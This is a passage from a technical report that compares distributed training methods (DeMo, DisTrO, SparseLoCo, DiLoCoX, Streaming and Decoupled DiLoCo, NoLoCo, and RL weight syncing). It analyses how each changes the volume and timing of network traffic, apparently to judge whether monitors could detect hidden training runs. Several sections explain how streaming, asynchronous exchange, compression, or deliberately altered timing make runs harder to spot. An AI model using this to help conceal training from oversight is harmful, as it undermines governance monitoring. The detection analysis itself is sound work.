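4. It converts these coefficients back into momentum values and subtracts some or all of them from its momentum. Whatever it did not send stays there and can build up until it is large enough to send.
5. The coefficients from all replicas are added together, and reversing the transform gives a combined momentum. In the main version, each parameter then moves by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of that momentum.

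Step 4 is a form of error feedback that needs no extra memory, because the momentum already stores what has not yet been sent. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the replicas kept sending much the same coefficients and the model learned less. Subtracting only 20 percent worked better than subtracting everything.

Each coefficient from the transform slightly changes all 4,096 parameters in its block, whereas a single momentum value would change just one. But tests by Sarfi and colleagues suggest that cutting the matrices into blocks provides most of the benefit even without the transform. The transform lowered the loss from 3.48 to 2.84 without blocks, but only from 2.87 to 2.83 with them.

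Peng and colleagues trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 chips. With k = 8, a chip training the smaller model uploaded 7.5 MB per step, compared with 637 MB in ordinary training with AdamW, which is the 85-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The reduction for the larger model, with k = 16, was 44-fold. In both cases, DeMo matched or beat AdamW on three standard benchmarks.

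These comparisons make DeMo look better than it is, because AdamW used recommended learning rates rather than ones tuned for these runs. In shorter, thoroughly tuned runs, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. Sarfi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.83 for DeMo and 2.69 for AdamW in a 512-million-parameter model, a difference of 5 percent. In the DiLoCo experiments, even a gap of 1.1 percent corresponded to about a fifth of the computing power.

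The two groups also disagree about whether DeMo is better than DiLoCo. Peng and colleagues found that DeMo gave better models at similar levels of compression, while Sarfi and colleagues got a lower loss from DiLoCo. Each group was comparing its own method with existing ones, and small differences in tuning could easily explain the disagreement.

### What Nous Research claimed for DisTrO

Nous Research, the company behind DeMo, had announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet) a few months earlier, in August 2024. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) described it as a family of optimizers that cuts communication between chips by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 without skipping any steps. They did not explain how it works and wrote that they did not fully understand why it works. According to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model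 using machines distributed*, DisTrO builds on DeMo, so the DeMo paper is the closest thing to a published description of DisTrO's method.

In the report's one full test, Nous Research trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 chips, once with AdamW and once with DisTrO. Each chip received 86.8 MB per step with DisTrO and 74.4 GB with AdamW, an 857-fold reduction. DisTrO's final loss was slightly lower (2.373 against 2.449), but its run took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. The report also mentions reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning, but gives no data for either. The only measured reduction, 857 times, is less than a tenth of the lower end of the report's headline claim.

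The 857-fold figure also depends on an unusual baseline. A full set of 16-bit gradients for this model is 2.4 GB, so the 74.4 GB baseline equals 31 sets, which assumes that in ordinary training each chip downloads a complete set from every other chip. In a ring all-reduce, each chip would receive just under two sets, or 4.65 GB, and DisTrO's download is smaller than that by a factor of about 54. The reduction in uploads would be larger, since each chip would have to upload only 2.8 MB per step if a server collected and passed on the data.

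The DeMo results don't support Nous Research's speculation that larger models might need relatively less communication, perhaps no more than small ones. With k = 8, the upload grew in proportion to model size, from 7.5 MB for the 300-million-parameter model to 27.6 MB for the 1-billion-parameter one. A larger model might tolerate a smaller k, but the DeMo paper's example without loss of accuracy used a larger k for the larger model.

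### SparseLoCo: fewer exchanges and smaller ones

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed at the company Covenant AI and several Canadian universities, combines DiLoCo's long intervals with top-k sparsification and 2-bit values. Earlier, Douillard and colleagues had found that setting part of DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients to zero made the model significantly worse, whereas lowering their precision did no harm. Sarfi and colleagues saw the same decline when they added top-k to standard DiLoCo, even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes it receives until these dominate the update.

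SparseLoCo removes the outer momentum. Its store of unsent values does a similar job, since it also carries past changes into later rounds. Each replica multiplies its stored values by 0.95, adds the new pseudo-gradient, sends the largest values in each block and stores the rest. All replicas then average the messages and subtract the result from the shared parameters.

The main test trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, using eight replicas. The percentages are the share of values each replica sent, and the totals are the upload per exchange times the number of exchanges.

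| Method | H | Upload per exchange | Upload over the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW, 16-bit | 1 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 15 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 1 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 15 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 15 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When it sent 3.12 percent of the values, SparseLoCo uploaded about 1/890 as much data as data-parallel training and had almost the same loss. It also had a lower loss than DiLoCo with a thirtieth of the traffic. In a larger test with 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for AdamW. Sarfi and colleagues also used the method for Covenant-72B, a much larger model trained over the internet. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies it to replicas that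 are split into pipeline stages.

The results at longer intervals are less impressive. The table below gives the loss for the same 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The first row is for DiLoCo, which sends every value, and the other rows are for SparseLoCo.

| Share of values sent | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
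| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |

At H = 15, a replica could send just over 3 percent of the values and still do better than DiLoCo. At H = 100, it did best when it sent 25 percent. During a longer interval, the replica learns from more text and more parameters change substantially, so a very small share of the values no longer captures the result. An operator who has already lengthened the interval therefore has less to gain from sparsification.

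This test may exaggerate the effect, though. The run had 2,445 steps, so there were only 24 exchanges at H = 100. A replica that sends 1.56 percent of the values at each exchange can send values for at most 38 percent of the parameters over the whole run. A full-scale run has thousands of exchanges, so the stored values have more chances to be sent. A much longer test would show how much of the penalty remains.

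### DiLoCoX

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses compression in training a model with 107 billion parameters, and claims a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary all-reduce training. The researchers, from China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs, used 160 chips in 20 machines and limited the links between machines to 1 Gbit/s to imitate a slow network.

DiLoCoX combines infrequent exchanges between replicas, every 125 steps at first, with four-bit values and a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two narrow ones. Replacing an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix with two 8,192 × 2,048 matrices, for example, halves the message from 67 million entries to 34 million. Low-rank messages also suit an all-reduce better than sparse messages do. *From $O(mn)$ to $O(r^2)$* proposes compressing a matrix from both sides, which leaves only a small square matrix to send.

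The three savings multiply to the 1,000-fold reduction in traffic that Qi and colleagues report (125 × 4 × 2, starting from 16 bits). The 357-fold figure is the increase in speed, from 10.4 tokens per second with plain all-reduce to 3,728 with DiLoCoX. The gain was this large because the chips in the all-reduce run spent nearly all their time waiting for the slow link. On fast data-center links they would wait much less, so the speedup would be smaller. In a second test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, cutting the traffic 500-fold made training only 32 times faster.

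The loss was 4.20 with DiLoCoX and 3.90 with all-reduce, which means a perplexity about 35 percent higher, though Qi and colleagues call the difference in quality "negligible". More than half of the gap came from compression, since the loss fell to 4.02 without it. The runs lasted only 4,000 steps and used WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. At 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. The experiment shows that a model of this size can start learning over a 1 Gbit/s link, but not that anyone could fully train it that way.

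The same study shows that methods that reduce communication by the same ratio can differ widely in quality. Qi and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with three methods, each set to a 500-fold reduction. The loss was 4.27 for DiLoCoX, 5.37 for OpenDiLoCo and 5.79 for CocktailSGD, an older method that combines sparsification and quantization. The test was hardly fair to OpenDiLoCo, because its reduction came entirely from H = 500, which meant its replicas exchanged data only eight times in the whole run.

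### Putting the ratios on one scale

The 146-fold compression figure comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each replica in that run sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. A full block at 32 bits per value takes 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as many. Compared with 16-bit values, the reduction is 73-fold. Neither figure includes the additional saving from exchanging data only once every 30 steps.

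The last column of this table compares a replica's total upload over a run with what it would upload if it sent one set of 16-bit gradients at every step.

| Method | Headline figure | What the figure measures | Reduction on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 44 and 85 | Upload per step, against 16 bits | 44 and 85 |
| SparseLoCo in Covenant-72B | 146 | Size of one exchange, against 32 bits | About 2,200 |
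| DiLoCoX | 357 | Training speed on a 1 Gbit/s link | 1,000 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 400 | Traffic over the run, against 16 bits | 400 |
| DisTrO | 857 | Download per step, against 31 full sets | 857 |

On the common scale, Covenant-72B moves from near the bottom to the top. The figure for DisTrO stays the same only because a chip that works through a server uploads 2.8 MB instead of 2.4 GB. DeMo and DisTrO reduce downloads much less than uploads. In an example from Peng and colleagues, eight replicas each send 32 coefficients per block with DeMo, which cuts uploads 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold.

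Multiplying the figures can count the same saving twice. Streaming DiLoCo's 400-fold reduction already includes a factor of 100 from skipped steps, and the other factor of four comes from 4-bit values. Even when two savings are separate, their product predicts only the traffic. Combining them may make the model worse, as it did when Sarfi and colleagues used very sparse messages at H = 100.

### The 100-billion-parameter example

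With an exchange every 1,000 seconds, as in the earlier example, compression changes the traffic as follows.

| What the replica sends at H = 100 | Data per exchange | Average upload rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every value at 16 bits | 200 GB | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Every value at 4 bits | 50 GB | 0.4 Gbit/s |
| A quarter of the values at 2 bits | 19 GB | 0.15 Gbit/s |
| 1.56% of the values at 2 bits | 2.7 GB | 22 Mbit/s |

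The third row adds one bit per parameter to mark which values the replica sends, and the last row uses the format from Covenant-72B. The evidence for 4-bit values is good, at least for two replicas. The last row is much more speculative, because the 512-million-parameter model with the same settings had a loss 12 percent higher than with ordinary training. At H = 30, the interval used in Covenant-72B, the average rate would be 73 Mbit/s.

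At the typical internet upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, sending 2.7 GB takes about six minutes instead of more than seven hours. On a 400 Gbit/s port, the burst shrinks from four seconds to about 55 milliseconds, but the peak rate stays the same.

Exchanging sparse messages may also remove the balance between uploads and downloads found in ordinary gradient traffic. With 20 replicas, each would upload 2.7 GB per exchange and download about 52 GB if it fetched all the other messages. Compression doesn't change when the replicas send data, so the exchange still recurs at the end of every interval.

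## When the data moves: streaming, overlap and asynchronous training

Volume and regularity are separate features of a training run's traffic. A run can send a little data at fixed times or a lot of data at irregular times.

Ordinary training follows a fixed schedule of transfers. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* includes a trace from a real run in which 256 chips trained an 18-billion-parameter model. In the trace, transfers competed for the same links 65,870 times but in only 1,488 distinct patterns, so nearly 98 percent of the cases repeated an earlier one.

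Developers have changed this schedule to make training more efficient. In DiLoCo, chips may sit idle while replicas exchange a large amount of data over a slow connection, and every replica has to wait for the slowest one. Streaming and asynchronous methods reduce this waiting, and their effect on detection is a by-product.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes one fragment at a time. The replicas still exchange each fragment every H inner steps, but at staggered times. With two fragments and H = 100, they exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so at H = 100 there is an exchange about every three steps. Each exchange is roughly 1/36 as large as a full one, so the total volume stays the same.

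All layers keep training between exchanges. A similar method, FedPart, freezes the layers that are not due for synchronization, but freezing them raised the loss by 20 percent when Douillard and colleagues tried it.

Streaming DiLoCo also lets the chips compute while a fragment is in transit:

1. When a fragment's turn comes, each replica computes the pseudo-gradient for that fragment and starts sending it.
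2. The replica takes τ more inner steps without waiting, and these also change the parameters in the fragment it is sending.
3. When the average arrives, the outer optimizer applies it to the shared values from the fragment's previous synchronization.
4. The replica blends the result with its own current values:

new value = α × local value + (1 − α) × shared value

In the earlier example of a DiLoCo round, one replica moved a parameter from 1.00 to 0.90, and the outer update set the shared value to 0.894. Suppose the replica had moved the parameter further, to 0.88, by the time this update arrived. With α = 0.5, the new value is 0.887. With α = 0, it is 0.894, and the replica loses the progress it made during the transfer. With α = 1, it stays at 0.88, and the other replicas have no effect on it.

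Late updates do little harm if the delay is short. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. Two replicas could also receive the same update at different steps, up to about five steps late, without much damage. This tolerance matters when their chips run at different speeds.

Douillard and colleagues say that using fragments reduces peak bandwidth, which they measure by how much data has to move at once. For a 24-layer model, that amount falls by a factor of eight. As with compression, the peak rate on a fast port may not fall, because the burst only gets shorter. But small transfers with a relaxed deadline no longer need a fast port, so an operator can use a much slower line without leaving the chips idle.

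### Simulated links and trained models

Douillard and colleagues simulated how the bandwidth between sites affects compute utilization, the share of time that chips spend computing instead of waiting for data. To reach 95 percent utilization, ordinary data parallelism needed about 100 Gbit/s with a 1-billion-parameter model, 200 Gbit/s with 10 billion parameters and 300 Gbit/s with 100 billion. Streaming DiLoCo with overlap needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s at all three sizes.

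The bandwidth requirement hardly grows with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the transfer. As a rule of thumb, doubling the width of a square matrix multiplies the data by four and the computation by eight. The simulation assumed that chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed and considered only the links between data centers, so a real run could do worse.

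The training tests used much smaller models, with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, and mostly two replicas. At 1 billion parameters and H = 30, the loss was 2.48 for Streaming DiLoCo and 2.49 for both original DiLoCo and data parallelism. At H = 100, Streaming DiLoCo was slightly worse than data parallelism for the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

In the 250-billion-token run, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit exchanges matched the loss of data parallelism while exchanging 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. Each method did slightly better on some standard benchmarks. Douillard and colleagues put the training time over a 1 Gbit/s link at 8.75 hours for Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours for data parallelism, compared with 6.75 hours on a link of unlimited speed.

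These tests support the claim that streaming and overlap do little harm to model quality with two replicas. But two replicas are the easiest case for any form of DiLoCo, and every model in the study was much smaller than the 100-billion-parameter model in the largest simulation.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps its replicas synchronized. If one fails, the others soon stop because they lack its next fragment. In April 2026, Google researchers removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each replica, called a learner, trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central "syncer" instead of with the other replicas. The syncer holds the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors.

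After every inner step, a replica sends the syncer a short status message. This gives the number of steps the replica has taken and the number of tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer does the following:

1. It waits until at least K replicas have reported. This minimum is the quorum, and most of the experiments used K = 1.
2. It waits a little longer, for a grace window, if there is time to spare before the replicas need the result. This gives slower replicas a chance to contribute.
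3. It collects the fragment from every replica that has reported, and leaves out the rest.
4. It combines the fragments, giving more weight to replicas that have done more work, and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends the new fragment to the replicas, which overwrite their own version and continue.

A replica's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Counting tokens in millions, a replica that has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps has a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. A replica that was offline half the time has processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A replica that lost half its chips has processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The third replica has a lower weight than the second, though both processed the same number of tokens, because its smaller batches made each step less reliable.

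The researchers used 24 fragments and H = 24, so the replicas send and receive one fragment at every step. Fragments made of whole layers can leave some steps with no transfer and others with a large one, so the researchers instead grouped individual matrices into fragments of nearly equal size. This made the traffic smoother and hardly changed model quality. The traffic still has one irregularity because the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, forms its own fragment that is much larger than the others.

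### Failures and slow chips

To test Decoupled DiLoCo against hardware failures, the Google researchers simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. The elastic form of data parallelism in the table can drop failed chips and, after a pause to reorganize, continue with the rest.

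| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The researchers then trained a real 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while imposing the failures of the 1.2-million-chip cluster. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for a model trained with elastic data parallelism under the same failures. The goodput figures depend on a failure rate and chip counts that the researchers chose arbitrarily. At 150,000 chips, the goodput advantage over the elastic method was only ten points.

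The Google researchers gave the same 5-billion-parameter data-parallel and Decoupled DiLoCo models identical further training. The DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on coding. In the nanochat experiment, by contrast, a DiLoCo model barely improved when Acker and colleagues trained it to chat. Since the Google model learned normally from a sound base model, the nanochat failure probably came from that experiment's poor base model and not from DiLoCo itself.

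Another test mixed two generations of chips, so some replicas ran more slowly than others. When the syncer waited for all eight replicas, goodput was 84 percent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the average vision score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often used an update from a single replica. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

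The version with the least coordinated timing trained a much worse model, while the successful version gathered several replicas' updates at a fairly consistent frequency. An asynchronous run may therefore still have some regular timing for a detector to find. The short status messages also follow the pace of the inner steps, even when a replica misses its turn to send a fragment.

### The run over four US regions

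The Google researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. The run used 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance capacity, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide, according to Google's announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). With 24 fragments at 16 bits per value, each fragment would average about 1 GB and take between 1.6 and 4 seconds to send at those speeds.

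The exchange fitted within a single training step, so the run was about as fast as one with all eight replicas in the same data center. Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they gave the data-parallel run only the minimum available bandwidth, while a company planning such a run would reserve more.

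The 12-billion-parameter run is good evidence that the timing works over real distances. The evidence on model quality comes from smaller models, with up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text and 55.3 on vision, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism.

### Gossip: changing who talks to whom

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, each replica's update reaches all the others at every exchange. In gossip methods, a replica exchanges data with only a few others at a time, and information spreads through the group over many rounds. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed at the company Gensyn.

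NoLoCo's replicas form random pairs every 50 inner steps. The two partners exchange their pseudo-gradients and the parameters with which each began the round, since these are no longer the same. Each replica then updates its parameters:

v_new = μ × v_old + η × Δ_pair + γ × (θ_old − θ_pair)

θ_new = θ_old − v_new

Δ_pair is the average of the two pseudo-gradients, θ_old is the replica's own starting point, and θ_pair is the average of the two starting points. The last term pulls the replica towards its partner, and γ sets the strength of the pull. In DiLoCo this term would be zero, because all replicas start each round from the same parameters. NoLoCo's replicas never become identical, but they move closer together as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

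A 6.8-billion-parameter model trained with NoLoCo across 16 replicas reached a perplexity of 16.6 on web text, compared with 17.3 with DiLoCo and 15.7 with data parallelism. NoLoCo's replicas exchanged data twice as often as DiLoCo's in this test, which may explain part of its lead over DiLoCo.

NoLoCo was also faster on slow links. With 32 chips and 100 Mbit/s connections, an inner step, including its share of the exchange, took an average of 15 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for DiLoCo. That gap is close to what Kolehmainen and colleagues predict for a tree all-reduce, which passes updates through several levels and takes longer as the group grows. But a NoLoCo replica sends two sets of values per exchange, about as much as in a ring all-reduce, so gossip doesn't clearly reduce the amount of data sent. Gossip's more reliable advantage is that no replica waits for the whole group. In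 a simulation of 1,024 workers, waiting for the slowest one made DiLoCo about 20 percent slower, not counting transfer time.

Gossip mainly changes which endpoints are paired in the traffic signature. LLMPrism, Jiang and colleagues' tool for mapping training jobs, groups chips that exchange data. In a single NoLoCo round, 16 replicas would look like eight unrelated pairs. But the partners change each round, so a few rounds will usually link all 16 into one group. With ten-second steps, a round lasts a little over eight minutes, so an hour of records would cover seven rounds.

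NoLoCo also adds frequent traffic that DiLoCo avoids. It splits each replica into pipeline stages and, at every inner step, sends activations to the next stage of a randomly chosen replica. The earlier figure for a model 8,192 numbers wide was 34 MB per text sequence, so a batch of 1,000 sequences would send 34 GB of activations across each boundary between stages. If the replicas were at different sites, much of this would cross the long-distance links at every step and make the run easier to notice.

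Other gossip methods keep some of the fixed timing. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) splits synchronization into two parts. In the first, replicas mix their parameters while they continue to compute. In the second, they stop computing to bring their parameters closer together.

### Three traces of the same run

The 100-billion-parameter example shows how much timing alone can change what an observer records. With H = 100, ten-second steps and 4-bit values (which also worked with eight replicas in Google's tests), each replica uploads 50 GB every 1,000 seconds, or about 4.3 TB a day, whichever schedule it follows.

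With ordinary DiLoCo, the replica sends the whole 50 GB at once. On a 10 Gbit/s line this takes 40 seconds, and the line then carries no training traffic for the rest of the 1,000-second cycle. The peak rate is 25 times the average. (If the chips wait for the exchange, the cycle lasts 1,040 seconds.)

With streaming, the replica can spread the same data over the whole cycle at a steady 0.4 Gbit/s. If it sends one of 100 equal fragments at every step, each fragment is 0.5 GB and takes ten seconds to send at that rate. On a 10 Gbit/s line, however, each fragment could go out in 0.4 seconds, producing a short burst every ten seconds. The traffic would then still be periodic, but with a shorter period than without streaming, and a one-minute record would contain about six bursts.

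In an asynchronous run, the replica sends fragments at less predictable times and sometimes misses a turn, but its traffic still averages about 0.4 Gbit/s while it is working. If it fails for a long time, it must copy the current parameters and both of the optimizer's running averages from another replica before it can rejoin. At four bytes per number, this is 1.2 TB in one direction. Decoupled DiLoCo limits recovery to H steps, so in this example the copy would have to finish within 1,000 seconds, at an average of 9.6 Gbit/s. The recovery would be far more conspicuous than the replica's normal training traffic, though it would look more like someone copying a finished model than like training.

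| Measurement | One exchange per cycle | Steady streaming | Asynchronous exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | Shows the 40-second burst | Shows nothing unusual | Shows mainly recoveries |
| Periodicity | Shows the 1,000-second cycle | Shows a ten-second cycle only if fragments go out in bursts | Shows a weak or changing rhythm |
| Cumulative bytes | 4.3 TB a day | 4.3 TB a day | About 4.3 TB a day, plus recoveries |

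A peak measurement can detect the first trace, but backups and other file transfers also fill a line for 40 seconds. The training run's bursts, unlike these transfers, recur on schedule, with about the same amount of data in both directions. To establish this, an observer needs records that cover many cycles and readings frequent enough to separate the bursts. Longer intervals between bursts require longer records. INTELLECT-1 exchanged data about every 38 minutes, so a full day would contain fewer than 40 exchanges.

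Counting cumulative bytes detects all three traces, because changing the timing does not remove any data. It is harder to decide how many bytes are suspicious. A replica of 128 chips in this example sends an average of 50 MB per second. The same chips would send about 2.6 MB per second if they were serving a model at the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. The training run therefore sends about 20 times as much data as inference would, compared with nearly 8,000 times as much under ordinary data parallelism. A factor of 20 is still easy to measure on a line that carries only inference traffic, but the run's 4.3 TB a day may not stand out if the line also carries backups and datasets.

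An operator could also change the timing of transfers on purpose, so the lack of a regular pattern is not evidence that no training is taking place.

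## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning: training that resembles inference

The training traffic described so far comes from pretraining, in which every replica learns from text and has to share the result with the others. Developers then train the finished base model further, either by fine-tuning it on smaller datasets or by using reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Most chips in an RL run generate answers, which is inference, so their traffic looks much more like that of a service with customers.

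### One round of reinforcement learning

When an operator spreads RL over several sites, a round usually goes as follows.

1. Groups of chips called rollout workers each hold a copy of the current model. They receive problems and generate several answers to each.
2. A checker scores the answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running the code the model wrote.
3. The trainer, a smaller group of chips, collects the scored answers and updates the model in one or more steps.
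4. The trainer sends the new parameters, or weights, to all the workers.

The workers don't need to exchange anything with one another, and the gradients stay inside the trainer. Problems and answers are text, so sending them creates little traffic. The weights are the only large flow, and they travel one way, from the trainer to the workers. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo et al., 2026) reports that each worker has to receive about 16 GB per round for a model with 8 billion parameters.

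### INTELLECT-2

In 2025 Prime Intellect used this arrangement to improve the mathematics and coding abilities of QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainer on one trusted cluster and workers run by volunteers around the world. Each round used 4,096 answers (16 for each of 256 problems), and the trainer took eight training steps on them.

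The trainer used a system called SHARDCAST to send the weights in pieces to relay servers, so workers could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Sending all 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. In the main run, enough checked answers for the next batch were ready 29 minutes after the broadcast ended, and the trainer took 21 minutes to process a batch. In a run with shorter answers, each of these steps took about 22 minutes.

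These stages overlapped, so new weights probably went out about every half hour. Each worker would then have downloaded 62 GB per update, an average of 34 MB per second. The text was much smaller. At two bytes per token, 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each (the longest target length) total 82 MB across all workers.

The overlap was possible because RL tolerates slightly outdated answers. INTELLECT-2 trained on answers from a version of the model at least two rounds old, and in tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a delay of four rounds caused no visible harm. The chips can therefore keep working while new weights arrive slowly. However, *Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) found that a related method, in which a larger model grades the answers token by token, can get noticeably worse when workers receive new weights only every few updates.

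The workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, so inference made up more than 80 percent of the run's computation. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow as models attempt harder problems and fail more often.

The gains in quality were small. INTELLECT-2 scored higher than QwQ-32B on a 2024 mathematics competition (78.8 compared with 76.6) but lower on following instructions (81.5 compared with 83.4). Kryś and colleagues point to later independent tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they say this may be due to RL methods in general rather than the decentralized setup. The run is better evidence that decentralized RL training is feasible than that it produces a stronger model.

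### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent the full set of weights every time, but most of them were probably the same as before because of rounding. A trainer usually stores each weight at 32 bits, while the workers use a 16-bit version. Near 0.75, values in the 16-bit format are about 0.004 apart. RL typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. These small changes can add up in the trainer's 32-bit copy, but a weight of 0.75 would need about 650 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit version changed.

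Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and more than 98 percent did over eight steps. Ruan and colleagues found that 1 to 3 percent of weights changed per step in several models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

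Both groups therefore send data only for the weights that changed, along with their positions. Miahi and Belilovsky send the new values, while Ruan and colleagues send the differences from the old ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor used the same idea in a commercial run to train a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters.

| Source | Parameters | Full weights | Changes only | Reduction |
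|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130-fold |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 GB | 202 MB | 79-fold |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | About 2 TB | "A handful of gigabytes" | Several hundred-fold |

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims a reduction of about 100-fold for a similar method. Unlike the strongest compression of pseudo-gradients, these methods shouldn't make the model worse, because they are designed to give each worker exactly the same weights as a full copy would. Miahi and Belilovsky checked that the weights matched on every transfer in a live run over the public internet.

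But the savings depend on RL's small steps. Ruan and colleagues put typical learning rates at around one millionth in RL and one ten-thousandth in pretraining. Steps 100 times larger would change far more weights each time, so the method would save much less in pretraining.

The incentive to send only the changes also depends on the network. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes made transfers 12 to 40 times faster for models of 30 billion to a trillion parameters, even on the assumption that 3 or 5 percent of the values changed. Yet *SparseRL-Sync* cites a system from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that updates a trillion-parameter model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. An operator with such a fast network has little reason to send less, so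 full-size broadcasts may remain common inside data centers.

### Cursor's run and its return traffic

Cursor's run used chips in three regions. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes to shared cloud storage, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. These clusters had no direct connection to the trainer, so an observer at one of them would have seen regular downloads from a large storage provider that many other customers also use.

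Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and small numerical differences can make the trainer choose different sub-networks for a token than the worker did, which disturbs learning. In this run, Cursor therefore had the workers return, along with the text, a list of the sub-networks chosen for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. With 60 layers and eight choices in each, that would be 480 numbers per token, or 960 bytes at two bytes each, compared with two bytes for the token itself. Cursor doesn't report how large this flow was, and compression may have shrunk it a lot. If it is close to this size in other runs, RL on mixture-of-experts models could be much easier to notice than it would be if workers returned only text.

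The workers also exchanged commands and results with simulated coding environments, which ran on ordinary processors in four regions. A deployed coding assistant produces similar traffic, so this part of the run would be hard to distinguish from customer use.

### When the trainer is spread over several sites

If one site can't hold the whole trainer, gradients or pseudo-gradients have to cross the long-distance links again. Miahi and Belilovsky tested DiLoCo in RL with four replicas and found that it mostly came close to ordinary data-parallel training. But the replicas couldn't train alone for hundreds of steps. The workers got new weights only when the replicas synchronized, so a longer interval made their answers more outdated. The largest stable interval was H = 8 for three of the models and H = 4 for the fourth.

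Each replica's message for the 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB when replicas sent only the changes large enough to alter a 16-bit weight. The final scores matched DiLoCo's to within the variation between repeated runs. With an exchange every 50 seconds, which Miahi and Belilovsky assume in their bandwidth estimates, each replica would still send an average of 35 MB per second. The 128-chip replica in the earlier example trains a model 14 times larger, yet sends only slightly more with DiLoCo at H = 100 and 4-bit values. Distributing the trainer therefore brings back the two-way exchange that makes pretraining recognisable.

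### Low-rank fine-tuning

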